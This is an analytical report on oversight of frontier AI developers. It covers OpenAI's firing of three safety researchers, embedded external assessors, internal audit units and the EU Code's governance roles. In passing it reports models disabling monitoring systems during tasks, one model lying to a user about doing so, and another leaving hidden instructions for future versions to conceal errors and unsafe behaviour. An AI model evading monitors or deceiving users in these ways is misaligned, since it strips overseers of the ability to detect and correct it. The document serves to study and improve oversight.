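On 8 October, the three dismissed researchers published a letter to board members, the SSC, the SAG and the Mission Advisory Council, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. They asked OpenAI to keep its recent promise to embed outside safety auditors, to preserve people's ability to monitor its most advanced models, and to support open dialogue between its own safety researchers and those elsewhere. They also feared that the way OpenAI had dismissed them would make former colleagues afraid to speak.

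The researchers say OpenAI gave them different reasons. Korbak wrote that the company told him it was firing him for the way he communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added in the post, which The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reproduces. He believed OpenAI actually fired him because he had warned for months that it was losing the ability to monitor what AI agents think.

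Balesni was told in his exit call that he had been speaking too much to outside safety organisations, which he took as an accusation of leaking intellectual property. He denied ever sharing any. According to the letter, quoted in ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), he had taken care to remove sensitive details from materials before sharing them. Wang wrote that OpenAI fired her for accessing an executive's email. She said she had previously needed the inbox for her work and could not get the IT department to remove her access afterwards.

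OpenAI's research leaders replied publicly on 9 October. They said a "thorough investigation" had found that the three violated clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the breach of trust went beyond what the letter described. They denied that the company had ever fired anyone for raising safety concerns and promised to remain "extremely forgiving" of good-faith mistakes. OpenAI also told NPR that the three had broken its policies more than once and that the problem was not limited to their work with an outside evaluation group. It strongly agreed with the letter's recommendations.

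### What would settle the dispute

Both accounts could be true. Talking to METR could have been part of Korbak's job, and he could still have done it in a way that OpenAI's rules did not allow. He later said that the company had accused him of using "unsanctioned channels". It matters a great deal whether OpenAI had told him beforehand which channels it approved, and whether it would have dismissed a less critical employee for doing the same.

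OpenAI had not publicly detailed the alleged violations when The Hans India reported on them on 23 October, so outsiders could not tell what information the three were accused of mishandling, who received it, or whether anyone was harmed. The disappearing messages do little to settle these questions. Careful people use that setting to limit what a thief or hacker could read, but it also destroys records that could prove an employee innocent or guilty.

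Mowshowitz writes in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* that most outsiders who discussed the case believed the researchers, largely because of OpenAI's track record. He mentions Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former employee who says the company fired him on a pretext after he took security concerns to the board. Such cases are a reason to be suspicious, but they aren't evidence about what these three people did. Mowshowitz also accepts that a company with good reasons for a dismissal might be legally and ethically unable to share them.

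The public reply came from OpenAI's research leaders, so management was describing its own decision. The SSC could judge the decision better because it can demand information from the company and compare the investigation's evidence with the written rules and OpenAI's treatment of similar breaches. A finding by the committee or an outside investigator should count for more than either side's posts.

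The researchers' worry about monitoring looks reasonable regardless of why they were dismissed. OpenAI has since disclosed two cases in which its models disabled monitoring systems while carrying out tasks. In one, GPT-6 Astra reportedly lied to the user about having done so.

### Control through access

The three had been fairly free to disagree with OpenAI in public. Korbak had written on Twitter that he was "quite unhappy with much of what OpenAI does" and very happy that he was allowed to say so. Balesni had written, while working there, that he thought AI was more than 10% likely to kill all humans. OpenAI said it objected to how the three handled information. So an employee can be free to publish an alarming conclusion but not to share the evidence that would persuade others.

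Suppose an OpenAI evaluator finds that the company's monitors regularly miss one kind of misbehaviour, and an outside assessor asks whether the monitors work. The security team, which has no role in judging the model, rules that the relevant transcripts are too sensitive to share. The evaluator can still think the monitors are inadequate, and may be allowed to tell the assessor so. But without the transcripts, the assessor has at most the evaluator's word, and will probably publish a milder finding than the evidence would have supported. The confidentiality ruling has then weakened the review, although nobody told the evaluator or the assessor what to think.

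Companies need such rules. A transcript may contain a customer's data or show an attacker how to get past the monitors, so it would be reckless to let every employee decide alone what to share outside the company. The evaluator in this example should obey the ruling while it stands. But the security team may refuse too readily, because people will blame it for a leak but not for a risk that an assessor failed to find.

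Unclear rules make this worse. An employee who shares too much with an assessor may lose their job, while one who shares too little will probably face no consequences. If employees don't know the limit, most will share much less than it allows. The letter asked OpenAI to explain how employees may work with outside safety organisations "so that no one has to guess where the shifting lines now are". This was a modest request, and an explanation would be useful even if OpenAI was right to dismiss all three researchers. The company's promise to forgive good-faith mistakes is much less reassuring to employees who don't know why it didn't apply in these cases.

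A written answer to each request would help, because employees could then prove they had permission. The evaluator should be able to appeal a refusal to someone outside the security team, and the company should at least tell the assessor when it is withholding something. Any legal protection for whistleblowers is a poor substitute for a routine way to ask permission.

### From outside tests to embedded assessors

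A year earlier, OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) dealt mainly with outside evaluations of models, which could confirm the company's safety claims or add evidence to them. Embedded assessors, who come from an outside organisation and have continuing access inside the company, can also study how it trains and monitors a model.

The case for giving outside evaluators more access became stronger after the Hugging Face attack. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argued that tests of a finished model could not have caught the incident, because the problem arose much earlier in development. A model can do damage inside the company before its release. The danger also depends on surrounding controls, such as whether monitors cover every use of the model, and testing the model alone may not reveal gaps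 in them. Apollo concluded that evaluators need access equivalent to an employee's.

Altman had promised "employee-like access" on 12 September, after Anthropic made a similar pledge. OpenAI then published principles for third-party assessments. At the end of the month, Apollo welcomed the companies' commitments in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), but warned that the evaluations "may not amount to much" if assessors lacked access or resources, or if their findings had little influence on decisions.

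On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations. The table draws on the assessors' announcements and on the parts of OpenAI's post quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* and Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

| Assessor | Subject | Arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months; two public reports |
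| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including any that its own tests missed | METR sets its priorities within that run; a second assessment, of monitoring, still needs an agreed scope |
| Transluce | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's tests for behaviour such as deception and manipulation | Six weeks from early December; a follow-up of about eight weeks intended for early 2027 |
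| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers; Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns |

OpenAI has reported that during training its GPT-5.6 Sol model began leaving instructions for future versions of itself to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from users, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. Apollo will have much more to work with than testers of a finished product do. It will be able to examine training data, the rewards a model received and its reasoning where available, and to question versions of a model saved partway through training.

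### Whom an assessor may talk to

Apollo may speak only to employees whom OpenAI has authorised, though it can suggest names. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* reports that if anyone else approaches Apollo's assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, thought that only two of the four organisations could really talk to employees. She said none of them could read OpenAI's internal Slack, the messaging system staff use to discuss their work.

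An approved list is better than the position Korbak described in one respect, because employees on it know they may talk to the assessor. But OpenAI chooses the list and may not think to include the people who know about a problem. An engineer who had seen a monitor fail but was not on the list would have to let OpenAI know they wanted to talk to the assessor. After the October dismissals, some might decide not to. Wang said she worried that employees would be "too afraid to tell the auditors what's really going on".

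Even if the conversation takes place, Apollo can't publish what it learns there unless OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo establishes it independently. This rule protects OpenAI from rumours and honest misunderstandings. It also gives OpenAI some control over a witness's evidence, although Apollo can report that OpenAI declined to attest and explain how this limited Apollo's conclusions.

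Access to Slack would partly solve the problem, since the assessor could find the engineer's complaint without the engineer having to approach anyone. It would also expose a lot of private conversation and unrelated business. OpenAI could limit access to the channels where staff discuss training and monitoring. Assessors would still find much there that no approved contact had thought to mention.

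### What an assessor may publish

Apollo and Transluce can publish independent conclusions, but OpenAI can ask them to remove confidential information first. OpenAI may also withhold material from Apollo because sharing it would be technically infeasible, create a security risk or expose intellectual property. It has agreed not to withhold information or request redactions only because a finding is unfavourable. The evidence for an unfavourable finding will often be confidential, so this promise may be hard to enforce.

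The main safeguard is the outside assessors' right to describe the restrictions placed on them. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this "meta-transparency" and treats it as essential to the pilot. Transluce will publish what access it requested, what OpenAI approved or refused, and how the refusals affected its conclusions. If OpenAI refused a request for transcripts from a particular month, readers would at least know to be suspicious about that month.

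Transluce will study at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but according to *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, it may publish results only about released models. Apollo argued for embedded assessment partly on the grounds that serious risks can arise before release. If Transluce finds such a risk in an internal model, the public won't learn of it from Transluce's report.

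Transluce must give its complete findings, without redactions, to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC). It can also take a dispute over access or redactions to OpenAI's executives and then to the committee, or raise it with the committee directly if that fails. OpenAI's own safety staff have less access, because the *Preparedness Framework* gives them no guaranteed route to the SSC. An OpenAI evaluator who can't get a warning to the committee might do better by explaining it to Transluce, provided OpenAI has approved the conversation.

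Transluce and its staff take no payment from OpenAI for the pilot, though OpenAI pays for the computing and provides devices and a workspace. OpenAI must also approve each assessor and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. These are ordinary concerns for a company giving outsiders access to its systems, but a company could also use its power to approve assessors to exclude a known critic.

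Goodfire seems less independent. Its main audience is the researchers whose models it studies, and Mowshowitz thought the arrangement looked a lot like contract work. He also cited a report by The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had turned OpenAI down. Goodfire's work could still make models safer, but it is closer to second-line support than to an audit.

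### Is this employee-like access?

Transluce writes that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. In October, METR wrote that outside researchers would ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions, and it outlined a broad survey of misaligned behaviour. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that METR's first assessment covers less than METR proposed. METR had also asked to analyse internal incidents, and gave Hugging Face as its example.

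Korbak called Altman's phrase "just an awkward overpromise" that OpenAI now wanted to retract quietly. Balesni recalled that in his last week at the company, outside auditors were negotiating for small improvements in access. He asked colleagues why they were negotiating at all, given Altman's promise. Both men have an obvious grievance, but on this point their criticism matches the published terms. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI, went further, objecting that the company had too much say over what the assessors could investigate.

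OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time. It pointed out that assessors may ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list and have a way to get a company statement about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's assurance work, said the company was giving deep access to "some of the most sensitive tools and models our researchers use". OpenAI also linked the programme to the White House accord it signed in September, in which it agreed to independent assessments of its safety controls.

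Beginning with a pilot is reasonable, and nobody seems to doubt the four organisations' expertise. But OpenAI could have called the programme a first step towards employee-like access and set dates for the rest. The only concrete next step in the published terms is Transluce's follow-up, which both sides intend but have not finalised.

Mowshowitz's most important criticism is that none of the subjects OpenAI chose for the four assessments covers whether the company follows its own safety practices and commitments. An assessor could therefore assess a model's behaviour very well without asking whether the SAG had seen the right report, or who decided what a disputed clause meant. Transluce's follow-up would come closest to checking this, because OpenAI intends to share information on how test results affect its decisions to release models.

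### How Anthropic compares

METR had worked inside both companies before the September pledges. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the risks from misaligned AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited written reasoning. METR stated that, apart from exceptions noted in the report, the companies' redactions hid nothing important to its conclusions.

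METR reviewed Anthropic's risk reports under publication terms much like OpenAI's, but with more flexible terms for interviews. Those reviews covered particular reports, whereas Anthropic's September pledge was for embedded evaluators with an employee's level of access. Anthropic's record is encouraging, but it doesn't settle whether those evaluators will be able to read internal messages and choose which employees they speak to. OpenAI made much the same pledge, and its terms fell well short on both points.

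## Proposals for an internal audit function that reports to the board

None of OpenAI's four outside assessments covers whether the company keeps its own safety commitments. An internal audit unit could check this regularly, with the same access as company staff, and report directly to the board. Schuett (2023) argued in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* that companies building the most advanced models should set one up. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, published by Francesca Gomez and four colleagues in December 2025, sets out what the unit might examine, who could staff it, how often it should audit, and what it would need to see.

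### What auditors could tell a board

Schuett argues that a board can find out little for itself, because outside directors work part-time and get most of their information from executives, who may tell them what they want to hear. A chief risk officer can report how large the risks are. The chief audit executive, who heads internal audit, tells the board how far to trust that report, for example by warning that its method is flawed.

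That method is often a set of tests on a model, and Schuett gives four reasons why such tests can mislead. The company may never have tested for a given ability. Laboratory results may not carry over to real use. The people who run the tests may also build the model and want to release it. Most tests show what a model does but not why, so a model that only pretended to behave would pass. Auditors could compare the company's list of tests with those of other developers, try to predict later results from earlier ones, and sit in on the meetings where staff interpret the results. If they had the skills, they could also test for deception themselves, much as Anthropic's stress-testing team does.

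Auditors would also check compliance with the company's safety policy. A policy may require a pause if safeguards are inadequate, but a pause is so expensive that the people who decide have a strong incentive to find the safeguards adequate. Schuett worries that they will comply only superficially, and wants auditors to attend meetings, interview staff and read documents to see whether this is happening.

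Schuett also suggests that whistleblowers could bring their concerns to the audit unit. An engineer whose research lead has threatened to fire them could talk to someone outside that lead's chain of command without revealing secrets to anyone outside the company. Schuett concedes that internal audit doesn't typically do this job. It could still be useful at Anthropic, where the RSO both interprets the policy and receives complaints about breaches of it.

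The evidence that these proposals would work is indirect. Schuett cites studies that associate internal audit with stronger controls, better fraud prevention and higher financial performance. But well-run companies may simply be more likely to have good auditors, and none of the studies was about a frontier AI developer. Schuett also considers OpenAI's board, which fired Sam Altman in 2023 and reportedly felt he had withheld important information. He thinks the episode shows how much a board's ignorance can matter, but admits it is hard to know whether an audit unit would have changed anything.

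### Auditing the oversight body

Gomez and colleagues sort the possible audits into three levels.

| Level | What auditors examine | How quickly findings go out of date | Cost and disruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Tests for dangerous abilities; whether filters and refusals work | Fast, as people find new ways around the safeguards | High |
| System | Access controls, logging, monitoring, incident response and protection against theft of the model | More slowly | Medium |
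| Governance | Board oversight, safety committees, release gates, escalation and overrides | Slowest | Low |

A release gate is a point where someone must approve a model before it goes further, and an override is a decision to go ahead without that approval. Auditing these at the governance level therefore means auditing the oversight body itself. At OpenAI, an auditor could check whether the Safety Advisory Group had seen a Capabilities Report for every covered model, how often leadership had decided without the group, and what reasons Altman gave for rejecting its advice. At Anthropic, the auditor could list every interpretation the RSO had made and note which ones had let a report go without a vote by the board and the LTBT. Anthropic doesn't have to write these interpretations down, so even the list would be new to the directors.

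This kind of audit can examine the substance of a decision. One example from Gomez and colleagues is an audit of how a company decides on deployment, in which the auditor must establish that these decisions "appropriately weigh cyber capability risks". The auditor can't establish this by assuming that the people who made the decisions were right. Anthropic's yearly outside compliance review, by contrast, covers only procedure.

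A governance audit can still miss serious problems. Gomez and colleagues give the example of Equifax, a credit-reporting company that hackers broke into in 2017. It had risk registers and written incident procedures but had not patched known weaknesses in its software. An auditor who looked only at the paperwork and the committees might have been satisfied.

The missing biological-weapons filters on Anthropic's contractor platforms were a similar problem, and no audit of the RSO's decisions would have revealed them. A system-level audit might have, since it tests whether logging and monitoring work in live use. But the audit would have had to include the contractor platforms, which Anthropic had not treated as a source of risk.

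The audit plan could also leave out the oversight body. Auditors usually rank subjects by the risk that remains after controls, and a committee may seem less urgent than a faulty filter. Gomez and colleagues' sample plan allots 100 days to tests of cyber ability, 100 to filters and 80 to incident response, but none to a governance audit. The plan is only an illustration, but a real one could easily have the same gap. Because the board approves the plan, the directors can insist on an audit of the oversight body, even if its members are executives they trust.

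### Expertise, delay and secrecy

Few people know both auditing and frontier AI. Schuett suggests that companies train some auditors in AI and some AI governance experts in auditing. Gomez and colleagues compare ways to staff the unit. Employees know the company and can keep sensitive material inside it, but outsiders may doubt that the company can audit itself impartially. Staff who move over from a safety team may also audit controls they helped design, unless they have to wait before auditing their old work. An outside firm can start quickly and has established methods, but it doesn't know how the company works in practice, needs to receive sensitive data, and may want to sell the company other services.

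The paper favours employing a chief audit executive who brings in outside specialists as needed. This seems sensible for AI companies, especially because the executive can change the specialists as the models change. A company can also change the arrangement over time. Monzo, a British bank, fully outsourced its internal audit in 2018, then shared the work with an outside provider, and had moved most of it in-house by 2024.

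One drawback of internal audits is delay. Schuett thinks auditors would plausibly have found flaws in the risk assessments for GPT-4, on which OpenAI had already spent six months, and that fixing them could have added weeks or months. He argues that this delay would have benefited society and perhaps OpenAI, since a rushed launch can be expensive. Alphabet lost about $100 billion in market value after Google's Bard chatbot made mistakes in a public demonstration. That example supports checking products before launch, but it is weaker evidence for auditing catastrophic risk, where the company may bear little of the harm.

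Most audits don't have to delay a launch, because auditors can set their own schedule. Auditors usually review high-risk areas every year and low-risk ones every two or three years. But Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major models come out about every 110 days, so the findings of a yearly audit could be three models out of date. They recommend yearly audits mainly for governance and stable technical systems, with more frequent audits after a serious incident or in areas that change quickly. Automated checks can run continuously between audits.

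The assumption that governance changes slowly looks doubtful for AI companies. Anthropic's policy went from version 3.0 to version 3.4 between February and July 2026, and the changes included new powers for the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT). A yearly audit could easily describe rules that no longer apply. Governance auditors should probably repeat their review whenever a company changes who makes decisions or who must approve them.

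For urgent problems, auditors can do a rapid review in six to eight weeks, which gives the board more limited assurance. Gomez and colleagues suggest triggers that include a deployment decision made without the required safety sign-off. Mira Murati's account of the supposed legal clearance at OpenAI would have been a good reason to start such a review. The auditors could have established what the lawyers had said and whether anyone had previously bypassed the Deployment Safety Board. But they might not have finished before the launch, so a rapid review can't replace a working release gate.

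The same paper partly answers the objection that auditors would see too many secrets. It distinguishes four kinds of evidence. Structural evidence, such as organisation charts and board minutes, shows who is supposed to decide. Procedural evidence shows how a test or control is meant to work. Operational evidence, such as interviews and incident records, shows what people really do. Technical evidence includes system logs and the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves.

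An audit of an oversight body depends mostly on minutes, documents and interviews, and rarely needs the model's weights. The interviews may be embarrassing because they can reveal how people get around the rules, but a thief couldn't use them to copy a model. The secrecy of a company's models is therefore not a good reason to keep auditors away from its safety committee.

Audits of the models themselves need technical evidence. A company can show it to a few cleared auditors in a clean room, a closed computer environment that records what they do and doesn't let them copy anything out. It can also limit how much they see and for how long, as OpenAI did when it let Apollo Research read the private reasoning of two models in 2025. If the company still refuses to share the evidence, the auditors should say they can offer only limited assurance and explain what they couldn't check.

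### When management accepts too much risk

The Institute of Internal Auditors' *Global Internal Audit Standards* (2024) set the rules for a chief audit executive who disagrees with management. The board hires and dismisses the chief audit executive, so executives who dislike a finding can't remove its author on their own. The internal audit unit must be free from interference, which would include executives narrowing the scope of an audit, withholding records or softening a report. At least once a year, the chief audit executive must confirm to the board that the unit is still independent and disclose any incident that may have compromised its independence.

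Suppose the reviewer in the invented biology case is a chief audit executive. The oversight body has ruled that the model is below the threshold, but the auditor thinks releasing it would create more risk than the company is prepared to accept. Under the standards, the auditor first talks to the managers responsible for the risk, listens to their reasons and tries to agree on a plan. If that fails, the auditor takes the matter to senior management. If senior management doesn't resolve it, the auditor must take it to the board, which decides what to do.

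The standards recommend keeping a record of the risk, the auditor's concern, management's reasons for not acting, the date, and the name of whoever accepted the risk. OpenAI gave the "intended meaning" of a disputed clause in its note on GPT-5.3-Codex without saying who had chosen that meaning. With a record like this, at least the directors would know who had chosen it.

Managers can't avoid the procedure by never making a formal decision. If they have made too little progress on promised fixes, the auditor may conclude that they have accepted the risk.

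The procedure doesn't let the auditor overrule anyone. Under the standards, resolving the risk is explicitly not the chief audit executive's responsibility. An auditor who ordered new safeguards could no longer audit them, and managers could start to treat the risk as the auditor's problem. So the company may start selling the model while the auditor still thinks it is too dangerous. The ruling binds the company's actions, but the auditor can still report to the board that the ruling was wrong.

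The duty to escalate only makes sense if rulings do not also bind the auditor's judgement. An auditor must escalate after concluding that management has accepted too much risk. If they had to treat management's ruling as correct, they could never reach that conclusion, and the board would never hear about the cases the duty exists for.

A harder problem is deciding how much risk is too much. Under the standards, auditors compare the risk that management has accepted with the organisation's risk appetite or tolerance, but Stelling and colleagues scored all twelve AI companies below 25% on defining their risk tolerances. If an auditor at such a company argues that a risk is too high, managers can reply that it is within tolerance. Before a dispute begins, the board needs to write down how much risk it will tolerate, preferably in terms that the oversight body can't redefine.

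The right body to hear the dispute also depends on who made the ruling. If executives made it, the board can judge it afresh. If a board committee made it, such as OpenAI's SSC, the auditor should be able to go to the full board. After that, the standards leave the decision with the directors, so a board that always sides with management can make the procedure pointless.

### How much a second opinion is worth

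The value of an independent auditor depends on how often the auditor catches what the oversight body misses. The following numbers are invented. Suppose the oversight body wrongly clears 20% of unsafe models (p = 0.2), and an auditor reading the same files would wrongly clear 30% (q = 0.3). If the auditor must accept the ruling, the company still misses 20%. If the auditor is free to disagree, the share that both miss is:

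pq + ρ√(p(1 − p) × q(1 − q))

Here ρ is the correlation between their misses. If ρ is zero, their misses are independent, and the chance that both miss is 0.2 × 0.3, or 6%. If ρ is 0.5, the chance rises to 0.06 + 0.5 × √(0.2 × 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.7), or about 15%. If ρ is roughly 0.76, the auditor catches nothing that the oversight body missed.

More scrutiny also produces more false alarms. Suppose the safety team and the internal auditors each wrongly object to 10% of safe models. If either can stop a release and their errors are independent, together they stop 19% of safe models (1 − 0.9 × 0.9).

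Under the audit standards, an auditor who objects to a release takes the objection to the board rather than stopping the release. Suppose the board backs the auditor 75% of the time when the auditor is right and 20% of the time when the auditor is wrong.

| Arrangement | Unsafe models released | Safe models stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Auditor must accept the ruling | 20% | 10% |
| Either can stop a release; independent errors | 6% | 19% |
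| Either can stop a release; correlation of 0.5 | 15% | 14.5% |
| Auditor escalates to the board; independent errors | 9.5% | 11.8% |
| Auditor escalates to the board; correlation of 0.5 | 16.4% | 10.9% |

When errors are independent, escalation prevents most of the unsafe releases that a veto would prevent and stops far fewer safe models. If 10 models in every 100 were unsafe, a veto would stop about six additional safe models for each unsafe release it prevented, compared with about one and a half for escalation. This result depends heavily on how well the board can tell a sound objection from a mistaken one. If the board never backed the auditor, the company would again release 20% of the unsafe models.

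The calculation assumes the auditor gives a second verdict on every model, which real auditors rarely do. They are more likely to review a sample of past decisions. That would catch fewer individual mistakes, but an auditor who found that the oversight body kept misreading the same threshold could reduce the body's 20% error rate for every later model.

### Dependence on the employer and on other reviewers

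Auditors who report to the board still face pressure because they work for the company. Schuett warns that senior managers often find informal ways to influence auditors, and that every audit unit has to keep working to stay independent. Gomez and colleagues say that auditors' incentives should not be tied to developing or deploying models. At a fast-growing AI company, where a successful launch can make employees' shares more valuable, that probably means not paying auditors in shares.

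The way a company judges its auditors can also make them timid. The Institute of Internal Auditors requires the chief audit executive to ask senior management, as well as the board, for feedback on the audit unit's performance. One measure it suggests is the share of the auditors' recommendations that management carries out, though it cautions that this share doesn't depend on the auditors alone. Auditors who cared too much about that number could raise it by recommending things management already planned to do. The institute's standards also require an outside assessment of the audit unit, which could reveal this problem. Schuett thinks companies need external auditors as well, for much the same reason.

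Having several reviewers may also be less useful than it appears if they rely on one another's work. Under the audit standards, as Schuett quotes them, the chief audit executive should coordinate with other reviewers and consider relying on their work, which avoids asking engineers the same questions repeatedly. Schuett goes further and recommends that reviewers at AI companies share their threat models and thresholds, and submit joint reports where appropriate.

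This would raise the correlation in the calculation above. If every reviewer starts from the same list of dangers, they will all miss any danger that isn't on it. AI companies already do poorly at looking for unknown risks. In Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025), OpenAI scored 3% on this, and Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI scored 0%.

Auditors could keep most of the benefits of cooperation by writing down their own provisional view before reading anyone else's, and by repeating some of the tests themselves. A joint report should also show where its contributors disagree, because otherwise the board may get one agreed opinion instead of two useful ones.

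### Which companies disclose an audit function

There is little public evidence that frontier developers use internal audit for catastrophic risk. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve companies with a published policy on such risks, including Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI. Stelling and colleagues gave only five of the twelve any credit for internal audit. An earlier scorecard, Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025), gives separate figures for five companies. The table adds their governance grades from Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026).

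| Company | Internal audit involved in AI governance (July 2025) | Use of external auditors (July 2025) | Governance and accountability (July 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 25% | 75% | B |
| OpenAI | 0% | 75% | C |
| Google DeepMind | 0% | 10% | C− |
| Meta | 0% | 10% | D+ |
| xAI | 0% | 50% | F |

The 2026 grades cover governance in general, so they don't show whether any company has since set up an audit unit. A zero in 2025 also doesn't rule out an audit unit whose work on AI isn't mentioned in the company's safety policy. But a board-level check that nobody outside the company knows about can't reassure the public, and employees with concerns may not know about it either.

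Microsoft does not appear in either scorecard. It wrote in its February 2025 framework that the document was subject to the company's wider governance procedures, including independent internal audit and board oversight. This is a clearer commitment than the 2025 scores suggest for Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI, and it at least formally puts catastrophic AI risk within the auditors' remit. It doesn't show that the auditors have ever examined a decision to release a model.

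Anthropic's partial credit is hard to interpret, because its current policy promises regular internal compliance reviews without specifying who conducts them. Its stock market listing may lead it to set up a proper audit unit, since Gomez and colleagues describe internal audit as standard at listed companies. But internal auditors have traditionally concentrated on finance, so the new auditors could never examine any of the RSO's rulings unless Anthropic's board puts the Responsible Scaling Policy in the audit plan.

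## What laws, codes and voluntary agreements require

Few AI companies have disclosed that their internal auditors examine catastrophic risk, but most of the largest have now signed documents based on the assumption that someone inside the company does. The European Union's code of practice divides responsibility for risk into four roles. At the White House in September 2026, six American companies signed an accord with four layers of controls and audits. Several US states have also passed laws.

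One hypothetical dispute is enough to compare the laws, codes and voluntary agreements. A company has a filter meant to stop its model from answering questions about making biological weapons, and in tests it blocks 95% of those questions. An internal committee rules that this is adequate, but the company's assurance team, which reports on whether the controls are good enough, thinks the filter should block at least 99%.

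### Who signed the EU Code

The EU's AI Act imposes extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk", which in practice means the most advanced models on the European market. Companies can show that they comply with the Act by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which is voluntary. The code's Safety and Security chapter covers the extra duties. The experts who led the drafting assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have to meet them.

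The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, the one relevant here. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the Code would hold back innovation and that Europe was on "the wrong path" (Euronews, 2025).

Meta still has to obey the Act. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that doesn't adhere to the Code must demonstrate compliance by other means. Meta could therefore divide the roles differently, but it would have to show that its arrangement satisfies the Act, while a signatory can point to the Code.

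### Four roles under Commitment 8

The chapter's eighth commitment covers who is responsible for what. The table is based on the text reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*.

| Role | Job | Who should hold it |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Oversees how the company assesses and reduces risk | A board committee, such as a risk or audit committee, or another independent body |
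| Ownership | Manages the risks and the response to serious incidents | Executives who run research or product development, and managers under them |
| Support and monitoring | Helps the risk owners, monitors their work and conducts risk assessments | At least one executive, such as a chief risk officer, who does not also run research or product development |
| Assurance | Tells the board, or another independent body, whether the company's measures are adequate | A chief audit executive, head of internal audit or sub-committee, with support from internal audit or an equivalent |

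This is close to the Three Lines Model. A company that follows the structure in the last column, as appropriate to its risks, is presumed to have met the measure on responsibilities. It may instead choose another structure that suits it, and the basic requirement mentions internal audit only "if available". So the Code strongly encourages an audit function but doesn't quite require one.

Even so, the presumption would change some arrangements at Anthropic and OpenAI. Anthropic's policy doesn't bar the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) from running research, but if Anthropic relied on the RSO as its executive for support and monitoring, it would have to keep the officer out of research and product development. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) seems to suit the oversight role, but the company would still need someone to provide assurance.

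The Code is weaker on separating assurance from the other roles. It has an explicit rule keeping the executive for support and monitoring away from the business activities that create the risk. It has no similar rule against that executive also providing the assurance, although professional audit standards would not allow auditors to judge their own work. A company could also assign assurance to a "relevant sub-committee", and the text doesn't exclude one whose members made the ruling under review.

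The Code is more specific about resources than most company policies. The company's management bodies must oversee the allocation of staff, money, computing power, and access to information and knowledge to everyone with a role. An assurance team that wanted to attack the filter with better techniques would have a good argument for getting computing time before the launch instead of after it. But the Code only requires the amount to be "appropriate", and the team has no right of appeal if the company gives it too little.

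### The filter dispute under the Code

The assurance team reports to the board in its supervisory role, or to another independent body, so that is where it should report that the filter is too weak. The team's job is to assess whether the company's measures are adequate, which it could hardly do by repeating the committee's ruling. But the Code sets no deadline for the team's report and does not require the report to mention every disagreement or the directors to reply.

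The Code also doesn't specify who decides whether a model's risks are acceptable. The company may go ahead with a model only if it has decided that they are, and its own governance rules determine who makes that decision. Either the directors or the committee might make the final decision about the filter.

The Code lets a company choose its own criteria for acceptable risk, so the committee could argue that the company's framework sets the standard at 95%. But the company must justify its criteria and add a safety margin for problems such as attackers getting around a safeguard. It must also assess the framework at least once a year after a model goes on the market, and sooner if something important changes. The assessment covers whether the company has followed the framework and whether the framework's measures are appropriate for the risks.

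A reviewer might have to accept the 95% figure when working on the first part but could reject it on the second, because "appropriate" means suitable and necessary for assessing or reducing systemic risk, regardless of the framework's wording. The Code therefore gives reviewers a standard that the company did not write. But it doesn't specify who carries out the assessment, so the company could give it to the committee's own staff.

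The company would find it harder to hide the evidence than the disagreement. Before releasing a model, it must normally send a Model Report to the European AI Office, which supervises these companies. The company may redact only what national security laws require. The report must include all test results relevant to understanding the risks, at least five random samples from each relevant test, and the limitations of the safeguards. The AI Office should therefore learn that the filter lets 5% of the questions through.

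The report must also explain how the company decided to proceed and whether outsiders influenced the decision. It doesn't have to mention any objection by the company's own assurance team. The company must keep track of its key decisions so that it can show them to the AI Office on request.

The Code's section on "healthy risk culture" gives staff some further protection. Its examples include letting people challenge decisions about risk, giving staff who assess risks enough independence, and not retaliating against anyone who gives the authorities information they reasonably believe to be true. But the Code offers these as indicators of a healthy culture, so it is unclear whether a company that ignored one of them in a single case would have broken its commitment.

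### Stronger rights for outside evaluators

The Code protects outside evaluators much more clearly than the assurance team. A company must usually have independent outsiders, as well as its own staff, test a new model. It can skip the outside testing if the model is similar to, or safer than, one that has already passed, or if an early search finds nobody qualified. If the search finds nobody, the company must account for the extra uncertainty when it judges the risk.

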